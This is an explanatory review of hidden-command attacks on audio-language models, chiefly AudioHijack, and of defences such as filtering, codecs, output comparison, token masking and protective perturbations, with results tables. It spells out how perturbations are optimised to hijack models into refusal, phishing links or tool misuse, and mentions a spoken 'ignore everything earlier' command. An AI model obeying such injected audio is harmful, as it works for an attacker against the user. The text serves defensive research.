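# Defences against hidden audio commands in speech AI models: attention monitoring and attackers who adapt to it

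## How a command can be hidden in sound

An audio-language model takes sound as well as text as input and answers in text or speech. Companies use these models for voice assistants, to transcribe and summarise meetings, and to answer questions about recordings of music or street noise. Some can also call tools to search the web, download files or send email on the user's behalf. An attacker can alter a recording's waveform very slightly so that the model carries out a command the attacker chose, while a person still hears ordinary speech or music.

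Researchers have tried to stop hidden commands by filtering the sound, warning the model in its prompt, retraining it and monitoring its attention. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "a mature offensive landscape" in attacks with "underdeveloped defenses". A defence that stops today's attacks may fail once attackers know how it works, so its test results mean little without a description of the attacker it faced.

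### From waveform to answer

Digital sound is a list of numbers. At 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech, two seconds of audio is 32,000 numbers between −1 and 1, each representing the air pressure at one instant. In earlier voice systems, a speech recogniser transcribed the words, a language model answered the transcript, and a synthesiser turned the answer into speech. This was slow, and the transcript left out the tone of voice and background sounds. Newer systems feed the sound directly to the language model.

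Luo and colleagues divide a speech AI model into three parts. An acoustic encoder, itself a neural network, condenses the waveform into a shorter series of vectors that describe its features. A projector converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In Qwen2-Audio, an open model from 2024, the encoder outputs 750 vectors of 1,280 numbers each.

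In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort the ways of joining sound to text into three schemes. A continuous-feature model uses the projected vectors unchanged. A discrete-token model has a codebook, a fixed list of typical sound vectors, and replaces each encoder vector with the number of its nearest entry, so that sound becomes a string of symbols much like text. Hybrid models such as Kimi-Audio use both. Discrete tokens discard acoustic detail, including cues that a safety mechanism might have used. Continuous features keep that detail, which, as Luo and colleagues point out, gives an attacker more to exploit.

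*A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes models that answer in text from those that answer aloud, which need an extra component to generate speech. An attack on the input can work on either kind.

### Attention weights

A language model draws on earlier tokens to produce each new one, and attention determines how much it draws from each. The model has a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head scores the earlier tokens for their relevance to the current token, then converts the scores into attention weights, one per earlier token, that add up to 1. The head then combines the information stored at the earlier tokens in proportion to their weights and passes the result on.

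An example with invented numbers shows how an attacker can shift a model's attention from the user's request to the audio. A user attaches a clip and types "Which language?" Suppose the sequence holds one token of system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), two tokens of request and four tokens of audio. As the model begins its answer, one attention head gives 0.10 of its attention to the system prompt, 0.25 to each request token and 0.10 to each audio token, so the request receives 0.50 in total and the audio 0.40. If an attacker has altered the clip, the same head might instead give 0.05 to the system prompt, 0.05 to each request token and 0.85 to the audio as a whole. The wording of the request is unchanged, but its share has fallen from 0.50 to 0.10, so this head passes on very little of it.

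Real prompts can hold hundreds of audio tokens, and real models have many heads, so a single weight tells one little. Chen and colleagues therefore use a total. For each token of the response they add up the weights on all the audio tokens, and they then average over the response, the layers and the heads:

W_audio = (1 / LH) · Σ_(layers, heads) [ (1 / |Q|) · Σ_(q in Q) Σ_(k in K) W(q, k) ]

Here L is the number of layers, H is the number of heads in each layer, Q is the set of response tokens, K is the set of audio tokens, and W(q, k) is the attention weight from response token q to audio token k. A high total shows that the heads draw information from the audio, but the answer may not depend on that information, because later layers can discard it.

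### Data and instructions in one sequence

Developers lay out a model's input with a template that marks off the system prompt, the user's turn and the start of the reply. In the template for questions about audio in *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026), the user's turn contains the typed request followed by a placeholder for the sound. Software replaces the placeholder with the vectors computed from the recording, enclosed between two markers. The recording therefore sits beside the typed request in the user's turn, where instructions to the model normally appear.

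The markers show the model where the sound starts and ends, but they do not prevent it from following instructions in between. A general rule against following spoken instructions would break uses such as voice chat, where the user speaks the request. In audio analysis, the user asks for something to be done to a recording. One clip can contain both a request and the material it concerns, as when somebody asks aloud about the song playing in the room. Developers therefore train models to act on spoken instructions. The training prompts in *LLaSO* (2025), a framework for research on speech models, include the line "If it contains a command, follow it."

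Text-only models have the same weakness. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document, and a model that was only supposed to process the content carries them out. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current language models enforce no security boundary between the instructions and the data in a prompt. The old telephone network had a similar fault, because control signals travelled on the same line as voices and a caller could whistle commands to the switch. According to Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), this was fixed by a redesign, standard by the 1980s, that gave control signals their own channel. Audio-language models still take in instructions and data through the same channel.

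Labels inside the sequence are weak protection. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built probes to measure which speaker a model internally assigns to a stretch of text, and found that the assignment follows the text's style regardless of its label. When they planted forged reasoning in prompts and tool outputs, the models treated it as their own thinking. The attack succeeded 60% of the time against frontier models, compared with near-zero baselines. The degree of confusion predicted success before the model generated any tokens. These experiments used text, so they apply to sound only by analogy, but they cast doubt on whether better markers around the audio would solve the problem.

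### The third party and the user

In a hidden-command attack, known in research papers as auditory prompt injection, a third party alters a recording so that the model obeys the attacker instead of the user. The user might upload a clip from the internet, a meeting assistant might process the voice of a hostile participant, or an agent might fetch a sound file from a chat message without being asked. The attacker controls only the recording and cannot see or change what the user will type or say. The user may well be listening, so the alteration has to go unnoticed.

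In an audio jailbreak, the user is the attacker and crafts audio to make the model answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. This is much easier than attacking another user, because the attacker writes the whole input, can adjust it to the exact request, and doesn't need to hide it from anyone. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* reports success rates above 86% for jailbreaks built on harmless-sounding audio against Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal, as judged by automated graders and human evaluators.

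Until recently, most work on attacking these models concerned jailbreaks. In eight of the nine earlier attacks that Chen and colleagues compare, the attacker also controls the user's spoken or typed instruction. Research on defences has also focused mostly on jailbreaks, and this is a bigger problem because a jailbreak defence can search the request or the answer for harmful content, while a hijacked model need not produce any. It might reply "Sorry, I'm unable to help" or run a web search, neither of which violates a safety policy. Only the mismatch with what the user wanted reveals the attack, so success against jailbreaks is little evidence that a defence works against hidden commands.

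### The perturbation as an optimisation problem

A perturbation is the small change that an attacker makes to a waveform to steer the model. To find one, the attacker solves an optimisation problem with two competing demands: a chosen output should become likely, and the sound should hardly change. Write x for the original recording, δ for the perturbation, c for the rest of the prompt, including the user's request, and r for the response that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the δ that does this:

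minimise −log p(r | x + δ, c), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

p(r | x + δ, c) is the probability that the model gives the wanted response r when it receives the altered recording x + δ and the rest of the prompt c. Minimising the negative logarithm of this probability makes the wanted response as likely as possible. The second part keeps the size of the change δ below a limit ε, which the attacker sets low enough that a listener should not notice the change.

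A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and can compute gradients through the model. The gradients show whether raising or lowering each number in the waveform would make the wanted response more likely. The attacker shifts every number slightly in the direction that helps, trims any change that has grown too large, and repeats. Each number changes only a little, but fifteen seconds of sound at 16,000 samples a second contains 240,000 of them, and the changes combine to make the wanted response more likely, unlike random noise of equal loudness.

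Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) posed the problem in this form for Qwen2-Audio in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*. They made short noises to get the model to output fixed sentences, such as "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events". The output matched the target sentence exactly in every run, at every loudness and length they tried. This was an easy case, because the model received the noise with an empty text prompt and no user speech, so nothing competed with the attack. In a hidden-command attack, c contains a request that the attacker has never seen, which causes most of the difficulty.

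The technique is older than audio-language models. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, altered recordings so that DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network, transcribed phrases of their choice. They also embedded speech in music and prevented speech from being transcribed. People could easily hear the perturbations of that period. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, placed theirs where louder sounds mask them. Tests with human listeners found the changes effectively imperceptible, and the attack still produced the chosen full sentence every time. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, studied commands that people hear as noise but voice systems recognise as speech, and noted that earlier attacks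 of this kind relied heavily on white-box knowledge. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, applied the idea to language models that take images and sound, with the user unknowingly passing the hidden instruction to the model. Their proof of concept covered two models, LLaVA and PandaGPT, and they did not try to make the perturbation inaudible.

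### AudioHijack

Chen and colleagues described their attack, AudioHijack, in an April 2026 paper for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. The paper is the most thorough study so far of hidden commands under realistic restrictions. They also tested several defences, including one that monitors the model's attention.

AudioHijack perturbs a recording so that the model is likely to produce a particular response, which includes the instruction. A language model continues from whatever it has already written, so a reply that opens by agreeing to download a file tends to be followed by the download. Chen and colleagues also considered mixing speech into the recording, but rejected it because people can hear it and because it works only on models that follow spoken instructions. Another option they considered was making the recording's vectors resemble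 those of a written instruction, but sound and text occupy different regions of a model's internal space, and the match tends to be unstable.

Discrete-token models replace each vector with its nearest codebook entry, which blocks the gradient used to optimise the attack. Chen and colleagues estimate the missing gradient, so one method works for all three schemes. It was harder to make the attack work without knowing the user's request in advance. In tests on Mistral's Voxtral-Mini, a perturbation tuned to one request worked on other requests only 18–65% of the time, depending on the misbehaviour. When such attacks failed, the model's attention had shifted back to the user's words. Chen and colleagues therefore optimised each perturbation against many sample requests at once, and also directly optimised it to draw attention weight to the audio.

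The first of these measures contributed most to the attack's success. Perturbations optimised against many requests kept a success rate above 77% on new ones. The explicit reward for attention raised success by 11–33 percentage points for single-request perturbations, but by only 1–14 points for those that already covered many requests. Attention to the audio also rose during optimisation when Chen and colleagues left the reward out. The attacker therefore adds some of the shift in attention on purpose, while the rest comes with a successful attack anyway. For any defence that monitors attention, it matters how much of this shift an attacker could do without.

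AudioHijack disguises its changes to a recording as reverberation, the echoes that any room adds to a sound. Ordinary perturbations add faint noise that often sounds like electronic hiss. AudioHijack reshapes the recording roughly as a room would, so a listener who notices the echo has no particular reason to distrust it. Chen and colleagues measured the remaining difference as about 700 to 1,000 times weaker in power than the recording. Its altered speech scored 3.16 on PESQ, an automatic estimate of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.5, compared with 2.23 for the better of two conventional methods.

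For these figures, Chen and colleagues used a reverberated copy of the original as the reference. This is fair for comparing methods, but it means the figures exclude changes caused by the reverberation itself. They also ran no listening test, so the claim that people cannot hear the attack rests on acoustic measurements and the published samples.

### How often AudioHijack succeeds

The tests covered 13 audio-language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters: nine continuous-feature models, three discrete-token models and one hybrid. Chen and colleagues defined six kinds of misbehaviour:

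- auditory blindness, where the model says that the audio is empty or that it cannot hear;
- refusal of an ordinary request;
- disinformation, such as a claim that scientists have proved the Earth flat;
- phishing, where the answer contains a malicious link;
- persona control, where the model starts to talk like a pirate, for instance;
- tool misuse, where it runs a search, downloads a file or emails out the user's calendar.

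For the five kinds of misbehaviour that didn't involve tools, they tried ten target responses on every model, each with 100 user requests that hadn't been used to make the perturbation, for a total of 13,000 attempts. The exact target text appeared in 89–95% of answers, averaged by kind of misbehaviour. When three commercial language models judged the behaviour instead, the success rate was 84–94%. They could test tool misuse on only three of the models, and they counted an attempt as successful if the model called the right tool with the right arguments and the call went through.

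The headline range of 79–96% spans the behaviour-based averages for all six kinds, and both ends come from tool misuse. A web search succeeded about 96% of the time in the most favourable format. Reading the calendar and then emailing it succeeded 79% of the time on average. Voxtral-Mini lowered that average by reaching only 59%, mostly because it kept asking the user to confirm before sending the email. In the disinformation tests, VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni sometimes corrected the planted falsehood later in the same answer.

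Judged by the model's behaviour, attacks on SpeechGPT, a discrete-token model from 2023, succeeded only 15–42% of the time, while success on the other twelve models averaged above 90%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to SpeechGPT's codebook, which has only 1,000 audio tokens, compared with more than 16,300 in GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio. With so few tokens, small changes to the waveform often leave the tokens unchanged, so the attacker has fewer ways to alter the model's input. The explanation is plausible, but SpeechGPT differs from the other models in many other ways, and comparing whole models cannot isolate the effect of the codebook. A coarse codebook would also remove much of what makes direct audio input useful.

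The attack succeeds less often in longer recordings. When Chen and colleagues altered only fifteen seconds of audio, the success rate for auditory blindness on Google's small Gemma-3n fell from 97% in a one-minute clip to 58% in a ten-minute one. Altering thirty seconds instead raised it to 89%. An hour-long meeting might therefore be harder to attack than a voice message, although their hardware did not allow tests beyond ten minutes.

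### Commercial agents and the need for weights

Chen and colleagues then sent recordings they had made using local copies of open models to three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral AI. The success rates, again judged by behaviour, were as follows.

| Misbehaviour | Microsoft, Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral, Voxtral-Mini | Mistral, Voxtral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory blindness | 88% | 97% | 57% |
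| Refusal | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Disinformation | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Phishing | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Persona control | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Tool misuse | 58% | 65% | 41% |

For the Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini agents, the attackers had an open version of the same model. For Voxtral-Small, they used perturbations made on Voxtral-Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a different and much smaller language model. The average success rate over the six kinds of misbehaviour drops from 72% on Voxtral-Mini to 45% on Voxtral-Small. Phishing, which depends on a precise web link, drops furthest, from 52% to 14%. All the figures in the table are somewhat inflated because Chen and colleagues sent only recordings that had already succeeded on the local model, though an attacker would naturally do the same.

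AudioHijack's main limit is that it needs the weights of the target or of a closely related model. Chen and colleagues concede that the attack still does not transfer well enough between model families. Many systems are exposed even so, because many commercial products run on open models, as Futurism's *The Quiet Place* observes. Meng Chen, the lead author, said a signal takes half an hour to prepare and then works whatever the user says. A company that keeps its weights secret and shares no components with an open model is much better protected against this particular attack.

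A model whose weights are private can still be vulnerable to hidden commands. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) attacked agents without inside access by playing disguised spoken instructions while the user was talking. Some of the signals were ultrasonic, some resembled background noise, and others were plainly audible but hard to follow, for example because they were in a foreign language. Against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the attacks succeeded 69% of the time on average, judged by the tools the model called in a sandbox. Liu and colleagues disguised synthesised speech rather than computing a perturbation from gradients, so many of their signals are audible to anyone who pays attention. Such attacks are much less stealthy than AudioHijack, but they can reach models whose weights have never left the company. A defence that relies on traces of a computed perturbation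 may not detect them.

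## Filtering or distorting the sound

A perturbation works only if the model receives something close to the exact pattern of changes that the attacker computed. A speech model usually transcribes ordinary speech the same way even after a little hiss or compression is added. Many defences therefore alter every recording slightly before the model processes it, in the hope of breaking the attacker's pattern while leaving the speech intact.

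Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT*, showed that whether added noise jailbreaks a model depends heavily on the noise's pattern. They optimised perturbations to jailbreak two open models, and counted an attack as successful if the reply agreed to the harmful request. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time on Qwen2-Audio and 92% on Llama-Omni. When they added random noise to the spoken requests instead, neither model ever complied.

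A defender can clean the input by giving the model only the altered recording, or compare outputs by running the model on both the original and the altered version and flagging the clip if the results differ. Cleaning doesn't require deciding which clips are attacks, but it degrades every user's audio. Comparing leaves harmless clips unchanged, but it at least doubles the computation and produces false alarms.

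### Noise, compression and codecs

*AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested three simple ways of cleaning a recording. Two were compression with AAC and MP3, formats that discard detail listeners barely notice. The third, Audio Turbulence, adds white noise, a hiss spread evenly over all frequencies. In ordinary audio jailbreaks, cleaning lowered the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted. Noise lowered it most, but the rate stayed above 20% by the more lenient of the paper's two counts.

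Chen, Song and colleagues also tested an attack in which a third party plays a sound just after an ordinary user has finished speaking, to make the model answer with a rude refusal. The success rate stayed above 90% whichever cleaning method they used. This resembles a hidden-command attack but is easier for the attacker, because the model only has to produce one fixed phrase and they set no limit on the size of the perturbation.

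Some of their sounds worked even without a perturbation. The simplest was a spoken instruction to ignore everything earlier and give the refusal. Compression formats are designed to preserve intelligible speech, so they can't stop a command that the model follows as speech. The same limit applies to the disguised spoken commands that Liu and colleagues played to commercial agents.

How well cleaning works also depends on how the sound reaches the model. Sadasivan and colleagues prepared a noise that made Qwen2-Audio output "Hey Qwen" even when played through the air. While optimising the noise, they applied random time shifts, background noise and gaps in the spectrum so that it would survive such changes. They played it from a laptop, recorded it on a phone, and cleaned both the recording and the original digital file with methods not used in the optimisation. The table shows how often the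 target phrase appeared in the output over ten runs.

| Cleaning method | Digital file | Recorded through the air |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sample rate changed by 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Sample rate changed by 40% or more | 0% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at 25–75% strength | 100% | 100% |
| Noise reduction at full strength | 70% | 0% |
| EnCodec at 24 kilobits per second | 50% | 0% |
| EnCodec at 12 kilobits per second or less | 0% | 0% |

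The noise reduction method was spectral gating, which mutes the parts of the spectrum that resemble background noise. EnCodec is a neural codec, in which one network compresses the sound into a short code and another rebuilds the sound from that code. It was the most effective of the three, probably because the rebuilt sound keeps the general character of the original but loses most of the fine detail that a perturbation consists of.

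The recorded version was much more fragile than the digital one, presumably because the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone had already damaged the pattern, so a small further change could break it. Filters should therefore protect a voice assistant from noises played in a café better than they protect a meeting summariser from an uploaded file, which is how AudioHijack arrives. The table covers only one noise and one target phrase, which is why nearly every entry is 0 or 100. Sadasivan and colleagues did not report how the filters affected ordinary speech.

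Djanibekov and colleagues measured how much adding white noise as a defence worsens Qwen2-Audio's performance. On clear recordings of people reading aloud, the word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken) was 2.64% without a defence. White noise raised it to 7.25% at the lowest of three levels and 27.88% at the highest. On a harder set of recordings, it rose from 5.25% to between 21% and 58%. They also scored the model's answers to open questions about speech, sounds and music on a scale from 1 to 10. White noise lowered the average score from 6.77 to between 5.25 and 5.96.

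Denoising degraded normal performance much less. The word error rate on clear recordings rose only to 3.40%, and the answer score fell to 6.28. The denoiser blocked 99.2% of the jailbreaks, whereas the undefended model resisted 20.5%. A program produced both figures by searching each reply for signs of agreement or harmful content, so a reply of gibberish would count as a blocked attack. Djanibekov and colleagues attribute the lost quality to excessive smoothing that removes useful acoustic cues, and they propose editing the model's internal activations instead.

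The figure of 99.2% is surprising because the digital "Hey Qwen" noise still succeeded 70% of the time under full-strength noise reduction, and both teams used a denoiser by the same developer. The most likely explanation is that Sadasivan and colleagues had made their noise robust to being played through the air, while the perturbations in *SPIRIT* came from a standard method without that step. A blocking rate therefore applies to a particular filter and attack, and may not hold if the attacker changes the attack.

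How well added noise works also depends on the model. In *ALMGuard*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) added the same level of noise to inputs for four audio-language models. One of the attacks they tested was AdvWave, a jailbreak that appends a computed burst of sound to a spoken request. With a language model as judge, noise cut its success rate from 86.4% to 3.7% on Qwen2-Audio, but only from 78.1% to 54.8% on Llama-Omni. Noise did not help against PAP-Audio, which uses persuasive wording instead of a perturbation. Its average success rate over the four models went from 41.2% to 42.9%.

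The most drastic way to clean a recording is to discard the sound and keep a transcript. *AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by putting the speech recogniser Whisper in front of Qwen2-Audio. The share of replies that an automatic safety classifier judged unsafe fell from 12.6% to 12.2% on one set of jailbreaks, rose from 16.7% to 31.1% on another, and fell from 42.5% to 3.2% on a third. Transcription removes the waveform and any perturbation in it, though an attack might corrupt the transcript itself. It also discards tone of voice and background sounds, as it did in earlier voice systems.

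### Removing part of the spectrum

Filtering seems more promising if the attack uses frequencies that speech doesn't need. A recording with 16,000 samples a second can contain frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, while the human voice lies mostly between about 300 and 5,000 Hz. An attacker can use the frequencies outside that range, along with sounds too faint to hear next to louder ones.

Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, closed off both hiding places in Kaldi, an open speech recogniser of the generation before audio-language models. They borrowed the model of human hearing behind MPEG-1 audio compression. For each moment n and frequency k, they compared the strength of the sound, S(n, k), with the level H(n, k) at which a person could just hear it, and deleted that part of the sound when

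S(n, k) ≤ H(n, k) + Φ

When the margin Φ is zero, the filter deletes sound that people can't hear, and raising Φ above zero makes it delete some faint audible sound as well. A second filter then removes frequencies outside the voice range, and the recogniser is trained on the filtered sound.

The defence was meant to make every successful attack audible, not to prevent attacks altogether, because an attacker with no limit on the perturbation can always replace the recording with a spoken command. In tests, an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it, still succeeded but had to add 24.33 dB of noise on average. In a listening test with 355 people, the resulting recordings were easy to tell from clean ones. No attack worked in tests with very aggressive filtering, but the recogniser then made more mistakes on ordinary speech.

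This trade-off is worse for audio-language models, because a filter tuned to the human voice removes much of what a user might ask about in a piece of music or a street recording. AudioHijack, developed by Chen and colleagues, also doesn't depend on inaudible sound. Earlier work had shown that simple filtering removes perturbations hidden beneath louder sounds, so they disguised theirs as room echo instead. A defence that forces the perturbation into the audible range therefore gains little.

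A defender might still look for the frequencies that a given attack depends on and filter those. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to distrust the results of that search. In an audit from October 2026, the researchers studied AdvWave-P, a version of AdvWave that spreads a faint perturbation over the whole recording, on Qwen2-Audio. The attack succeeded at a rate of 0.767 on 520 harmful requests, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They then split the perturbation into eight frequency bands and tested the attack with one band deleted at a time. Deleting the top band cut the success rate to 0.054.

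The top band's effect may reflect its energy rather than its frequency, so it is weak evidence for a filter that removes the highest frequencies. That band was also the widest, and it held about a fifth of the perturbation's energy. Each band's share of the energy predicted its place in the ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.95. When Chen, Kim and colleagues redrew the bands so that each held the same energy, deleting any one of the eight left a success rate between 0.07 and 0.16. Deleting the lowest of the original bands, which held about a tenth of the energy, still reduced the rate to 0.24.

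Cutting any one of the eight bands out of this perturbation made the attack fail much more often, because a finished perturbation is a single solution to an optimisation problem and depends on all its parts. In a test on 50 requests, the attack's success rate was 0.80 with all eight bands and 0.28 with seven. Turning the whole perturbation down to remove the same amount of energy barely affected the attack, with success rates of 0.75 to 0.79, but this also changes the waveform much less than cutting out a band does.

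An attacker who expects some frequencies to be removed can compute a new perturbation that does without them. In a pilot with 20 requests from a different collection, Chen, Kim and colleagues optimised new perturbations restricted to a random half of the frequencies. These succeeded at an average rate of 0.86, compared with 0.95 with the full spectrum. The earlier drop from 0.767 to 0.054 measured how fragile one finished perturbation was, not how easily an attacker could do without those frequencies.

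The pilot has limits beyond its size. The random halves were scattered across the whole spectrum, whereas a real filter usually removes one continuous stretch. Perturbations confined to a single band scored only 0.00 and 0.25 for the two bands tested, and the two bands together reached only 0.40. A filter that left just a narrow band might stop the attack, but it would also remove most of the recording. The audit also deleted frequencies from the perturbation alone and kept the speech whole. A filter in a product has to process the two mixed together, so its drawbacks for users remain unmeasured.

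### Comparing two runs of the model

Detection by comparison began with speech recognition. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018), Zhuolin Yang and colleagues compared a transcript of a clip's opening with the matching part of a transcript of the whole clip. For ordinary speech, the two should be similar. A perturbation is designed to produce one complete target sentence, so its opening alone may not produce the opening of that sentence. They flagged clips whose two transcripts differed too much.

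*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) reports that later researchers defeated this check by including opening segments of various lengths in their optimisation. They fooled the detector every time, with very little extra perturbation, and judged the original test against adaptive attackers incomplete.

WaveGuard distorts the clip instead of shortening it. It works in four steps:

1. The recogniser transcribes the clip.
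2. A program distorts the clip, for example by lowering its sample rate and raising it again.
3. The recogniser transcribes the distorted version.
4. The program measures how far the transcripts differ and flags the clip if the difference exceeds a threshold.

The character error rate is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. Suppose a song request carries a hidden command, and the recogniser outputs "unlock the door" before the distortion and "play the song" after it. The transcripts differ by 8 edits and the longer one has 15 characters, so the rate is 8/15, or 0.53. For a harmless clip, the distortion might change "play the song" to "play the son", which is 1 edit in 13 characters, or 0.08. A threshold between these two values separates the clips.

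Hussain and colleagues reported that WaveGuard reliably detected four attacks on speech recognisers. They also tested it against a white-box attacker, meaning one with complete knowledge of the defence. Two distortions that rebuild the speech from a description of how it sounds held up better than simple compression and filtering. One was linear predictive coding, which represents speech as a source of sound shaped by a filter, much as the throat and mouth shape the voice. The other reduced the clip to its energy in a set of frequency bands and reconstructed a waveform from that.

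An audio-language model has no single correct output to compare. Asked twice about the same song, it may word the answer differently, and a high character error rate would then mean nothing. When Chen and colleagues tested WaveGuard on AudioHijack, they therefore compared the model's predictions before it settled on any words. For each possible next token a model computes a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Let p be the probabilities for the original clip and q those for the altered clip. Their measure, the symmetric logit divergence, is:

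D = KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_t p(t) · log( p(t) / q(t) )

The sum runs over all possible tokens t. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. Its value depends on which set comes first, so the formula adds the values for both orders. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the model gives them probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. D is about 0.004 if a distortion changes these to 0.88 and 0.12, and about 0.88 if it changes them to 0.50 and 0.50.

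Chen and colleagues used the same measure for token masking, which they adapted from UniGuardian, a detector built for text. The model processes the full clip, then processes it again with some audio tokens hidden. They treat a large divergence between the two runs as a sign of attack. The reasoning is that an ordinary recording is redundant, so losing a few tokens changes little, while a perturbation may need all of them.

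Neither WaveGuard's distortions nor token masking worked well enough to use. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. WaveGuard's distortions all had an AUC below 0.6, while token masking had one between 0.71 and 0.85, depending on how many tokens it hid.

Masking had an equal error rate of 0.21 at best and 0.36 at worst. This is the rate at which the share of attacks the detector misses equals the share of harmless inputs it wrongly flags. If a service received 10,000 clips and 10 were attacks, a detector with a rate of 0.21 would catch about 8 of the attacks and raise about 2,100 false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more attacks through.

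WaveGuard probably failed for two reasons. Chen and colleagues suspect that the four distortions they tried (quantisation, resampling, filtering and linear predictive coding) don't remove changes shaped like reverberation. Such changes are spread over time and frequency much like ordinary room sound, which these methods largely preserve. They also found that logits were too unstable to be a useful signal. If a distortion changes the model's predictions for harmless clips about as much as for attacks, no threshold can separate the two.

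Chen and colleagues tested WaveGuard's idea more than WaveGuard as designed, because they used a new measure and the settings recommended for speech recognisers. They included only one of the two distortions that had best withstood an informed attacker in 2021, linear predictive coding, and it did no better than the rest. That is discouraging, but the other distortion, reconstruction from frequency bands, might deserve its own trial.

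Chen and colleagues found that masking tokens often had little effect because the model was so confident in the altered audio. Masking fewer tokens worked better than masking many, probably in part because heavy masking also removes real content from harmless clips and so changes their predictions too. The belief that perturbations are brittle came from attacks on speech recognisers that only had to work once, on one input. An attack optimised to work with requests its author has never seen must tolerate some change, and may well tolerate a few missing tokens.

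### A protective perturbation

Jin and colleagues propose ALMGuard, a defence that adds a perturbation to every input to make the model more likely to refuse harmful requests. They assume that a model with safety training contains "safety shortcuts", input patterns that trigger a refusal, and that a defender can find them by optimisation, just as an attacker finds patterns that trigger compliance.

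ALMGuard changes the spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands at each moment. Write S for the spectrogram of a jailbreak recording, δ for the protective perturbation, and m for a mask that is 1 in the bands the defence may change and 0 elsewhere. The defender looks for the δ that does this, on average over a collection of jailbreaks:

minimise −log p(refusal | S + m · δ), subject to ‖m · δ‖ ≤ ε

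The defender solves the same problem as the attacker in the previous section, but the target response is a fixed refusal sentence. The same δ then protects every later input, so the defence adds almost no computation.

The mask keeps the perturbation away from bands that the model needs to understand speech. For each band f, Jin and colleagues calculated how strongly a small change affects the refusal, g_refusal(f), and how strongly it affects transcription, g_speech(f). They ranked the bands by the ratio

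s(f) = g_refusal(f) / ( g_speech(f) + a small constant )

and for most models changed only the 48 highest. On Qwen2-Audio, this made a large difference to ordinary use. The word error rate was 6.85% without the defence, 8.70% with the masked perturbation, and 26.85% with a perturbation over all 128 bands.

Across four models and six kinds of jailbreak, ALMGuard lowered the average success rate from 41.6% to 14.6%. Most of the gain came from attacks that use computed sound. AdvWave's success rate fell from 53.5% to 4.6%, while that of PAP-Audio, which uses persuasive speech, fell only from 41.2% to 36.0%. ALMGuard also lowered the quality score for ordinary answers, though Jin and colleagues call the effect negligible. The score fell from 6.25 to 5.69 on Qwen2-Audio, nearly as far as with plain noise (5.65), and from 7.26 to 6.02 on Qwen2.5-Omni, where the defence had to use all 128 bands.

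All of these tests are static, meaning the attacks were made without regard to the defence. Jin and colleagues also ran an adaptive test on Llama-Omni, in which the attacker knew the protective perturbation and added it to the input at every step while optimising AdvWave. They report that ALMGuard reduced the success rate by 11.9% from the original attack's 78.1%. Whether they mean percentage points or a relative reduction, the attack still worked in about two thirds of attempts, compared with 2.9% in the static test on the same model.

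ALMGuard describes its defence's performance against the adaptive attack as strong robustness, since every other defence tested did worse. That's a generous reading, because those other defences largely failed. The adaptive attack succeeded more than 70% of the time against noise, smoothing, downsampling and each of two warning prompts. Optimising the attack through the smoothing filter even made it stronger, perhaps because a sound made to survive one distortion is sturdier in general.

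Liao and colleagues retested ALMGuard in September 2026 to compare it with AEGIS, their own defence, which intervenes inside the model. Their results on Qwen2-Audio were very different from the original ones.

| Test on Qwen2-Audio | Undefended | With ALMGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AdvWave, Jin and colleagues | 86.4% | 3.1% |
| AdvWave-P, Jin and colleagues | 80.8% | 11.7% |
| PAIR-Audio, Jin and colleagues | 45.0% | 34.9% |
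| PAP-Audio, Jin and colleagues | 47.6% | 46.2% |
| AJailBench, Liao and colleagues | 12.55% | 13.09% |
| JALMBench, Liao and colleagues | 16.70% | 22.73% |
| SACRED-Bench, Liao and colleagues | 42.45% | 43.55% |

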